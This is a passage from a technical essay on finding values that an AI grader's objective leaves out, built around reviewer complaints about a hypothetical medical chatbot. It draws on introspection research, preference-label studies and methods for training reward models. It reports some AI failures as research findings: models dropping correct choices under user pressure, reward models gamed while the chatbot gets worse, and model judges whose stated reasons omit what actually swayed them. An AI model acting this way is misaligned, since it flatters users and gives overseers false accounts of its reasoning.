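The two checklists differed much more when the researchers used them to predict whether a comment came with one star or five, based only on which questions the comment matched. Predictions from the final checklist were right 70% of the time, and those from the ten general questions 62%. Always guessing one star would also be right about 62% of the time, because 1,113 of the 1,793 comments had that rating. A checklist can therefore cover nearly every comment and still be almost useless for telling good notes from bad ones.

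The process may also have discarded real concerns. One question the model couldn't apply reliably was about avoiding speculative language, which clinicians may well care about. When a question fails this test, developers need a better definition or a better grader. Zhou and colleagues also warn that merging similar questions may have lost some nuances.

A broad label can even mislead developers. One of AutoLibra's metrics for CoGym is called "Autonomy and Proactiveness", so developers can't tell from the name whether users wanted more autonomy or less. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the criterion about confidence came from complaints that the chatbot always began with "I'm not sure" or "I don't know". The full instruction was not to begin with these phrases. Users may have disliked the phrases only when a good answer followed, but a medical chatbot that followed this rule might hide real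 uncertainty.

A label can also be too narrow. "Doesn't tell men with high prostate results to book a biopsy" fits the original complaint, but it doesn't apply to an answer that orders a woman to start taking statins. Analysts can test a label on answers about other medical subjects. If it never applies, it is too narrow, and if it seems to explain nearly every rejection, it is probably too broad.

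Language models don't reliably draw these boundaries where people do. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) had models describe faults in AI-written text and sort them one at a time, adding each to an existing group or starting a new one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical groups, the models' groupings of real faults scored 0.11 to 0.14 against people's, but standard clustering algorithms did worse, at 0.05 or less. In one case, the model merged "Wrong topping" and "Wrong variables", two faults in processing pizza orders, into "Entity Mislabeling".

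Some of this disagreement arose before the grouping, because even the better models' descriptions matched people's in only about two thirds of cases. On artificial data, made by rewording a known list of faults, agreement was 0.50 to 0.73. Models seem better at recognizing a reworded complaint than at deciding which different complaints belong together. Sorting faults one at a time also helps with large collections. When GPT-4o received all the artificial faults at once, its agreement fell from 1 with 100 faults to 0.05 with 1,000.

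In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), experts found model-written codes (labels) clear and relevant but weaker on nuance and implied meaning. They also noted that strong justifications sometimes made weak codes hard to spot. Analysts should therefore read the remarks in each group, not only the model's summary of them.

### Comparing candidates with the scored dimensions

Some groups will describe qualities that the objective already scores. Zhu and colleagues compared their metrics for Sotopia with the seven dimensions that experts had designed for it. One metric closely matched the experts' dimension for achieving goals, and three were more specific parts of "believability". Others, such as negotiation tactics, had no counterpart. Only metrics without a counterpart are candidates for omitted values. More specific metrics may still help a grader measure an existing dimension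 better.

The chatbot's analysts can make the same comparison with accuracy, completeness and clarity:

| Stated reasons | Quality | Already scored? |
|---|---|---|
| "Decides for the patient"; "asks what he wants" (praise) | Leaves the decision to the patient | No |
| "A bit cold"; "like reading a lab report" | Warmth | No |
| "Doesn't say how long he can wait" | Gives all the relevant information | Yes, as completeness |
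| "Full of jargon" | Is easy to understand | Yes, as clarity |

The complaints about waiting and jargon suggest that the grader gave those answers too much credit for completeness and clarity. The other two groups become candidate dimensions, and their definitions need to settle difficult cases. For example, an answer "leaves the decision to the patient" if it explains the reasonable options and lets the patient choose. It can still recommend one if the patient asks. In an emergency, such as sudden chest pain, the chatbot should tell the patient to call an ambulance, and a grader should mark the dimension as not applicable.

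## How well people's stated reasons match what drove their choices

The candidate dimension "leaves the decision to the patient" is based on reviewers' written explanations. If those explanations were rationalizations and reviewers actually rejected the prostate answer because it was long and dense, the company could add the dimension and get long, dense answers that offer a choice, which reviewers would still reject.

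Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people know the reasons for their choices. People often give reasons that did not influence their choices, but under some conditions their explanations are very accurate.

### Reasons that merely sound plausible

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

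People can also credit something that had no effect. In another of their studies, 152 students read part of a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving students found the story, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased its impact.

In a third experiment, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They said these features had made them like him less. A reviewer who is annoyed by a bossy answer might find its wording unclear, and sincerely give that as the reason for rejecting it.

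Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging which causes seem plausible, not by observing the actual causes. The weave of a stocking seems a more plausible reason for liking it than its position on a table. Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea by varying five facts about a job applicant in her application, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers judged her and then estimated how each fact had affected their judgments. Observers who hadn't read the application guessed what the effects would be.

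| Judgment | Correlation of readers' estimates with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' estimates with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers and observers were both right about what influenced the readers' judgments of intelligence, where most people share a sensible theory of what should count. On the other judgments, both groups made much the same mistakes. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Critics who reanalyzed the data concluded that readers had some access to the causes of their judgments.

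The chatbot company could also use observers. It could tell a second group only that reviewers had rejected an AI's answer to a man with a high prostate test result, and ask them to guess why. If they guess "decides for the patient" as often as reviewers write it, the complaint may reflect a common idea about medical advice rather than anything in this answer. Respect for the patient's choice may still be worth scoring, but scoring it might not reduce rejections.

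Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that something other than position may have mattered more to the shoppers. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the stockings study are mistaken about what introspection should be able to reveal. A shopper could truthfully report that the last pair seemed softer without knowing that its position had made it seem so. Because reviewers may not be able to report influences like this, developers can show answers in random order and look for position effects in the reviewers' choices.

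### Defending a choice one didn't make

The stockings study showed a pattern across a group, but it couldn't identify any one shopper whose reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had just turned down, and asked why they had chosen it.

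People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Generously counting swaps they identified afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice. Of the people who missed every swap, 84% believed they would have noticed such a trick.

Some explanations fitted only the face the person had been handed, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Raters found the explanations for swapped choices just as emotional, detailed and certain as those for ordinary ones. Developers therefore shouldn't trust a reviewer's explanation more because it sounds confident or detailed.

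Wu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, using the kind of task that produces preference labels. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After four of these choices, the page that asked for an explanation showed only the answer the worker had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

Workers pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so they let 91% pass (with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 workers missed all four swaps. Wu then used language models, with manual checks, to trace what each explanation was about:

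| Content of the explanation | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this is the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the answer the worker originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One worker had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

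Cases like this are less common than one might infer from the 91% figure. Among the 111 explanations that had specific content and no objection, 69 (62%) matched the original choice. These workers may have written from memory without looking closely at the page, or noticed the swap and assumed a software fault. Nine workers who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. But a reason that matches the original choice can still be a rationalization, since people can choose an answer for its length and then cite a more respectable merit.

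Vague explanations are a separate problem, because analysts can't group or test a comment like "Good response. I like it", even if it is sincere. The company reduces this problem by asking reviewers, on its form, to highlight the words that prompted each reason.

### From swapped choices to ordinary ones

A swap experiment shows that people can write a fluent explanation for a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't measure how often their explanations are wrong when nobody has tampered with the choice. In the experiment, the page misleads workers about which answer they chose, and those who trust it will naturally look for merits in the answer it displays. In ordinary reviewing, the page displays the answer the reviewer did choose, so the merits they find on a second look may be the ones that first attracted them.

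Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people invent most ordinary explanations too, because explanations of swapped and unswapped choices looked alike. But they could identify false reasons only by comparing them with the face the person had chosen. In an unswapped trial, the person is holding a photo of that face, so an invented reason could still fit it. The similarity could mean that people usually invent reasons, or that invented reasons resemble true ones.

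Some people may also change their minds after a swap. Wu cites later experiments in which swapped faces influenced people's next choices and reversed answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. The reason a person gives could then be accurate about their new preference without explaining the old one.

### Model judges and wrong labels

Wu also tested whether AI judges were harder to fool. Fifteen language models compared 200 pairs of answers and gave reasons, and Wu then calmly but falsely told them that they had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time, although their first replies were still in the conversation. When those replies contained a choice but no reasons, acceptance rose significantly for four models, including DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%.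 Six models still rejected the claim almost every time.

Open pressure worked much better than a false claim. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 of the 15 models because a coding error affected the other two. A model can therefore keep track of its choice and still abandon it to please someone. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

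Wu trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. The preferred answer's average lead in score over the other answer fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. The smaller model still ranked most pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

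The halved lead is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should lead by about 2.2 points. If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, A's share of wins becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and even a perfectly trained model would give A a lead of only about 1.05 points. The lead has halved, but A still wins.

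Wrong labels do more damage when they affect close decisions. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest leads left it mostly intact. With half of all labels reversed at random, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. But the model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

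These results don't show how many labels are wrong in practice. The software had saved the workers' original choices correctly, so the 91% figure isn't an error rate for labels. But Wu's workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many choices were close, careless or a matter of taste.

### Moral judgments and missing reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments come mainly from quick intuitions, and that people use reasoning mostly to defend those judgments afterwards. His best-known evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have protected sex while on holiday. In a 2000 study by Haidt, Björklund and Murphy, 20% of participants initially said this was OK. An interviewer then countered the others' objections, but even after they had run out of good arguments, the total rose only to 32%. The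 researchers called this continued disapproval without adequate reasons moral dumbfounding.

*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the original study was never published and that a later attempt to replicate it failed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report that attempt in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. They argue that many people don't believe the story's assurances that no harm will result. Someone who still expects harm has a reason for disapproving, even if the interviewer refuses to accept it.

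Analysts could make the interviewer's mistake. Suppose a reviewer writes that the prostate answer might push the man into a procedure he doesn't need. An analyst who knows that the man's doctors would recommend a biopsy might dismiss this reason as a rationalization, even though the reviewer really doubts that the biopsy is necessary.

Where dumbfounding does occur, it also gives developers a reason to keep unexplained rejections. A reviewer who writes "I don't know, it just feels wrong" may be reacting to a real fault, and demanding a better argument might only lead the reviewer to invent one.

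### Evidence that people can report accurately

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can usually report accurately what they are thinking at the moment, for example by thinking aloud while they solve a problem, but are less reliable when they are asked later or asked about causes they never paid attention to. By this account, the shoppers failed because the researchers asked about something they had never thought about. The chatbot company could ask some reviewers to comment aloud as they read an answer, before they decide whether to reject it.

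Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students and added a guided interview after one of the three swapped choices. The photograph stayed face down while the interviewer helped the student relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked how the student had chosen, such as what they had looked at first and how they knew they had decided, but never asked why. After 17 to 45 minutes, the student turned the photograph over.

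Students detected the swap, either immediately or later, in 20 of 25 cases (80%) with an interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one. They detected it immediately in 32% of cases with an interview and 10% without.

The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped, although the researchers checked that the questions contained no hints about the faces. The larger uncertainty is whether the interviews helped people know their reasons or only remember the faces. Recalling a face for half an hour should make it easier to notice when a different one is substituted, and people can remember a face well without knowing why they liked it. The interviews are also far too long to use for hundreds of reviews, but asking reviewers a few questions about how they reached a decision would be easy to try.

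Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested more directly whether people's stated reasons are accurate. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, which varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights.

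The correlation between each participant's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of movies. About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which makes accurate reporting easy. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Among 147 experts on decision-making, the average prediction for the home studies was 0.44, and only three experts predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

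Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's argument that observers do just as well. They showed observers a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred the weights. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. Participants therefore seem to have known something about their decisions that observers couldn't work out from the choices or common sense.

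Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, has a much less encouraging result. Only 12.9% of 471 people ranked first the attribute that appeared to matter most in their choices. With nine attributes, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which is not much information for estimating nine weights, so some mismatches may come from errors in the estimates rather than in people's reports.

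The home and movie studies are more relevant to reweighting than to omitted values. Participants saw every attribute with a label, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A reviewer of the chatbot might correctly report caring more about accuracy than clarity, but be unable to say what is wrong with an answer that is both accurate and clear. Participants also described a pattern over 100 choices, while a reviewer explaining a rejection describes a single decision.

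### Conditions that favor accurate reasons

The best evidence that people report their reasons accurately is for **concrete features with an obvious connection to the choice**. People did well at reporting the influence of labeled attributes of homes and of facts that clearly bear on intelligence. By the same logic, reviewers should be more reliable about a wrong dose than about tone. Nisbett and Wilson also speculated, without testing it, that people overlook the influence of things that didn't happen. If they are right, reviewers will more readily complain about an order to book a biopsy than about a missing question, even when both faults take the decision away from the patient.

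**Immediate reporting** has less direct support. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget the real causes and fill the gaps with plausible ones. But they didn't compare different delays, and people in their studies made mistakes within seconds or minutes. Asking reviewers for their reasons promptly is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee accurate answers.

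Strong preferences probably help people notice a swap, but the evidence is indirect. Wu cites studies in which people immediately noticed 33% to 50% of swaps in their own moral or political views, compared with 13% for faces, but these experiments used different methods. Wu also found that language models accepted false claims more often when their preference was "weak", which meant only that the model had disagreed with the dataset's human label. Neither result shows that people with strong preferences know the reasons for them.

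**Expertise** seems to help where training supplies clear rules. Nisbett and Wilson cite studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, and in almost all of them, the weights the experts said they used at least partly matched those inferred from their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson suspect the experts were reciting what they had learned rather than observing their own thinking. Morris and colleagues found no reliable link between how accurately people explained their choices and how much experience they had with that kind of choice. A doctor who says they rejected an answer because of a dangerous omission is probably giving the real reason, but may know no better than a patient why an answer feels cold.

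Individuals also differ greatly in how accurately they explain their choices. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful weren't reliably more accurate. The company can check its reviewers by comparing their reasons with their decisions. If a reviewer often complains about answers that decide for the patient, and rejects 15 of 20 answers that do so but only four of 20 that don't, the complaint fits the decisions. If another reviewer makes the same complaint but rejects 10 of 20 in both groups, it probably isn't what drives that reviewer's rejections. Even the first reviewer might be reacting to something else the rejected answers share, such as a curt tone, which analysts can check by editing one quality at a time.

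## Using model-written critiques in place of human explanations

Human explanations are slow and expensive to collect, while a language model can produce critiques of thousands of answers at little cost. The chatbot company could use such a model in three ways:

- The model lists possible faults in the prostate answer, and reviewers decide which ones are real and matter to them. A false critique mostly wastes reviewers' time.
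- The model learns that a reviewer rejected the answer and guesses why. A wrong guess that sounds plausible could enter the data as if the reviewer had written it.
- The model accepts or rejects answers itself, and its critiques replace reviewers' explanations. If the model doesn't care whether patients get a say, the complaint may never appear.

### Finding faults for people to judge

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticize summaries of stories and articles. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more faults than people who worked alone. When a summary's writer had planted a fault, people found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The help didn't make people noticeably less careful, since the writers considered 71% of the faults people reported with help valid, compared with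 73% without.

People who were shown the model's critiques adopted about as many of them as unassisted people found on their own. This implies that they wrote only about half as many critiques themselves as the unassisted people did. A team looking for omitted values should therefore collect reviewers' explanations before showing them any critiques. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can identify a poor answer without being able to name the fault, so a critique that names no fault doesn't show that the answer is good.

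*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. Contractors planted bugs in AI-written code and rated critiques of that code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT. It caught substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

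CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims are more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

CriticGPT could also direct attention to overrated answers. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person who checked the answer using the critique found a substantial fault 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers rated 6% of "flawless" answers as having a substantial fault. Some of the difference arises because people rechecked only the answers CriticGPT had flagged, but that selection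 is itself useful to a team that can read only a few high-scoring outputs.

### Measuring how well models guess people's reasons

A model can be good at finding faults and still be wrong about which fault led a reviewer to reject an answer. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues measured rationale consistency, their term for how many of reviewers' stated reasons a model can reproduce.

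The researchers took 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, with reviewers' explanations of which answer was better. GPT-5 split the explanations into single reasons and merged duplicates. They kept pairs with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4. For each pair, every tested model compared the two answers, listed five reasons and gave a verdict. Another language model scored how well each of the tested model's reasons matched each human reason, from 0 for no match or only a vague one to 1 for the same point with the same key details.

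Each reason can count in only one match, so a model can't earn credit several times for one sweeping remark. The method finds the set of matches with the highest total score, S, for each pair of answers. Then

rationale consistency = average of (S / number of human reasons)

Suppose reviewers gave three reasons for preferring another answer to the prostate answer: it decides for the patient, it doesn't say how long he can wait, and it is full of jargon. A model gives five reasons. Its first, that the answer "orders a biopsy without asking what he wants", scores 1 against the reviewers' first reason. Its second, that the answer "gives no timescale", scores 0.75 against the reviewers' second. The other three are about layout and match none of the reviewers' reasons. S is 1.75, so the model scores 1.75 / 3, or 58%, on this pair.

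Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best scored only about 0.4. Changing the model that did the matching made little difference, and the ranking was similar on 207 pairs of creative-writing samples with explanations from other reviewers.

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Two reviewers who reject the same answer often give different reasons, and Wang and colleagues don't report a score for how well one reviewer's reasons match another's. The chatbot company could calculate one from its own forms. If a typical reviewer reproduces 45% of the reasons that others give, a model that reproduces 40% is nearly as good as a person at guessing those reasons.

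### The same verdict for different reasons

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with reviewers' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted short ads for "Tips" that encouraged people to play their game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100. Reviewers preferred answer B, though they noted that it left out the idea of playing in advance. They noted that answer A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters.

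Both models also chose B. o3's explanation mentioned A's length and missing name, as well as B's omission of "play in advance", matching three of the four human reasons. o3-mini's reasons were that B had appealing emoji, clear labels and a heading that described its ads as under 100 characters. None of these matched the human reasons, and o3-mini had apparently relied on the heading instead of checking the length. A developer who used o3-mini to explain the reviewers' choice might add a scored dimension for emoji.

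In the example, o3-mini seems to have reached the right verdict from superficial features. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model that hides its real goals, and nothing in the example suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

A generative reward model writes a critique before choosing the better answer. Developers usually train one by rewarding verdicts that match people's choices. With only two answers to choose from, a model can often be right by luck or for a bad reason, and the training then reinforces whatever critique it wrote.

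Wang and colleagues combined two scores:

reward = reason score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict matches the human choice and 0 otherwise, so good reasons get no credit when the verdict is wrong. The reason score depends on which of the model's reasons match human ones and how early they appear. At each match, the method calculates the share of the model's reasons so far that match. It then divides the sum of these shares by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons and matches in first and third place, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matches are in fourth and fifth place, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

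| Rationale consistency | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| After training on verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| After training on the combined reward | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the models' reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding verdicts and reasons together nearly eliminated such reasons and also improved the verdicts. On two benchmarks, the larger of two models trained this way averaged 84.6%, compared with 80.3% after training on verdicts alone. Human explanations therefore contain useful information that preference labels lack. Rewarding reasons alone didn't work, because the model's verdicts stopped following from its reasons.

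The gain on creative writing was only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 12.1 on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data. The model may have learned mostly what HelpSteer3's reviewers tend to mention.

The way GPT-5 split the explanations also makes omitted values harder to find. It was instructed to keep only specific faults and to drop praise, subjective remarks and points on which reviewers contradicted each other. It would probably drop "a bit cold", and also a complaint about bossiness if another reviewer had called the same answer respectful. A model trained on the remaining reasons gets no credit for raising the complaints that are hardest to articulate.

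### R-Align and the decisive reason

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, set a different standard. A critique passes if it names the decisive reasons in a reference explanation, even if it misses minor ones. When the verdict is correct but the critique fails, they call it spurious correctness.

The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose the answer people preferred in 74.7% and 74.1% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though its reward kept rising. Across a handful of reward models, the chatbots' performance correlated at 0.95 with the share of HelpSteer3 verdicts that were both correct and properly justified, but at only 0.37 with the share that were correct.

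R-Align gives a reward only when the verdict is correct and the critique passes. On HelpSteer3, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its rate of spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%.

These results are weaker evidence about human reasons than they seem, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of three human reviewers. For the other two benchmarks, it saw only which answer had won and had to justify that result. Its justification may be sensible, but it isn't evidence of why anyone chose that answer. Gemini 3 Pro also decided which critiques passed, so its own spurious rate of 5.6% on HelpSteer3, the lowest of any model, is probably too low. People who checked 53 of its decisions mostly agreed with them, but they used the same references.

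GPT-5 with extended reasoning had a spurious rate of 11.7% on HelpSteer3. This is compatible with the low rationale consistency that Wang and colleagues found, because a critique can identify the decisive fault and miss most of the others. A model might therefore be adequate for guessing the main reason for a rejection but often miss other things the reviewer noticed, which could easily include omitted values.

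### Extending 12,000 explanations to 48,000 unexplained choices

Most datasets of human choices contain few or no explanations. The EnGRICH method (Li, Wang and colleagues, *EnGRICH*, October 2026) uses 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human explanations to help train a reward model on another 48,000 pairs that have only preference labels.

1. A large language model turns each human explanation into a list of key points that a good critique should cover.
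2. A smaller model, the list writer, learns to produce such lists from the question and the two answers, without seeing an explanation.
3. A checker compares the reward model's critique with the list and marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect.
4. The list writer then practices on all 60,000 pairs. On pairs without explanations, it earns more when its lists give higher scores to critiques that led to the right verdict than to critiques that led to the wrong one.

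If m key points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

keypoint score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers two of four key points and omits the others scores 4 / 6, or 0.67. If it gets the other two wrong instead, it scores 4 / 8, or 0.5. A false claim about the prostate answer therefore lowers the score more than leaving a point out.

The reward model gets one point for a correct verdict, plus a bonus based on the keypoint score, and nothing for a wrong verdict. When all its attempts at a pair are wrong, it revises one using the key points and the checker's marks, without access to which answer people preferred.

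| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| After training on verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| After training with EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The extension to unexplained choices was essential. When Li and colleagues used the key points only for the 12,000 explained pairs, Gemma averaged 67.4%, no better than when trained on verdicts alone. Of its correct verdicts, 22.1% had unreliable critiques, compared with 17.1% under the full method.

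But nobody recorded people's reasons for the 48,000 choices. A list of key points counts as good if it favors critiques that reach the right verdict, and several different lists could do that, just as several principles can predict the same choices. EnGRICH is therefore better suited to applying known concerns to more answers than to showing that people have a new one.

### How accurately models report their own reasons

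If a model replaces the reviewer, its critique is supposed to explain the model's own verdict. A critique that gives the same reasons as humans may not do this. For example, a model could reject the prostate answer for its length but write about the patient's right to choose, because people usually give that reason.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe what drives their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences about one kind of purchase. For example, an imaginary person named Macbeth was buying a condo and gave different weights to five attributes, such as floor space and ceiling height. The training data included 50 of each person's choices but not the weights.

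The researchers used new choices by the models to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations for untrained versions of the models were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't simply guessing what most buyers want. After further training to report the correct weights for half of the imaginary people, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled.

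People did better in the home studies by Morris and colleagues, but they were reporting their own preferences, not ones researchers had just taught them. Plunkett's results also concern a general pattern of choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the models may have stored knowledge about their preferences without being able to observe a decision as they make it. Such a model could correctly report that it usually favors short answers and still misreport why it rejected a particular answer.

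Models can also omit influences that people would be unlikely to admit to or notice. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models generally mentioned an attribute more often in their reasons when it mattered more to their choice of hotel (median rank correlation of about 0.69). But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total importance, and models mentioned it in at most 0.7% of their reasons. Shoppers in the stockings study likewise never mentioned position. Brand accounted for only 2.0% of the total importance, yet one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons.

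*The Silent Judge* (2025) found the same kind of omission when models compared pieces of text. Labels giving an answer's author or date shifted the models' verdicts, but their critiques never mentioned the labels. The company should therefore hide scores and sources from model judges too, and estimate what drives their verdicts from the verdicts themselves.

Asking another model to check the reasons may not help. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three model judges read explanations of why a request had been denied and rated 84% to 89% of them as correct or nearly so. The ratings barely distinguished explanations that gave the true reasons from those that didn't, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One judge scored 0.97 on the more concrete question of whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved.

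### Faults that only people or only models notice

Even a model that reproduced every reason people gave for rejecting an answer might not reveal why they rejected it. Like the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, a model trained on human explanations may only become good at predicting what people will say. It would learn people's rationalizations along with their real reasons, and reproducing either would raise its rationale consistency.

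A critic can also overlook a value because its training never included it. The company can test for this with a value it already knows about. For example, it could remove every comment about leaving decisions to patients from the training data, then show the critic answers that give orders. If the critic doesn't flag those answers, the company can infer little from the absence of other values in its critiques. A general-purpose model may pass this test because its other training data covered medical ethics, but a value peculiar to the company's patients would be harder for it to catch.

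A critique can also be valid without matching any human reason. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several sound reasons can support the same verdict, but argue that this matters little in practice because the strongest models nearly always agree with the references. That argument is weak when a strong model also wrote the references. CriticGPT's success at finding faults in "flawless" answers shows that people overlook real faults, and a method that scores critiques only by agreement with people gives no credit for finding them.

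The company can ask reviewers about these unmatched critiques after they finish their own explanations. Suppose the critic writes that the prostate answer never tells the man he can get a second opinion. The reviewer first checks whether this is true, then says whether it would have changed the decision. Analysts should label any reason the reviewer adopts as model-suggested.

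## Testing a stated reason by editing the output

A reviewer rejected the prostate answer and wrote that it "decides for the patient". If that fault caused the rejection, removing it should make people accept the answer more often. The company can check this with a counterfactual edit, which changes the quality the reviewer named and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. The test doesn't depend on people knowing their own motives, so it works just as well for reasons that a model suggested.

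### Three versions of one answer

The editors prepare two rewrites of the answer's last line:

| Version | Last line |
|---|---|
| Original | "Book the biopsy this week." |
| Edited | "If you choose the biopsy, book it this week." |
| Control | "Arrange to have the biopsy within seven days." |

The edited version no longer gives the order but keeps the deadline, because removing the deadline would change the medical advice. The control rewrite changes about as much text but still gives the order.

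The grader then scores all three versions. The rewrites should get the same scores as the original for accuracy, completeness and clarity. If a score changes, the editors try again. A doctor should also check the rewrites, since the grader can be wrong.

Each version goes to a separate, randomly chosen group of reviewers who have never seen the answer. The reviewer who made the complaint would probably recognize the change and might accept the new version just to be consistent. Reviewers who saw several versions could guess what the company was testing.

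### Calculating the effect

The effect of the edit is the change in the acceptance rate, minus the change that the control rewrite produces:

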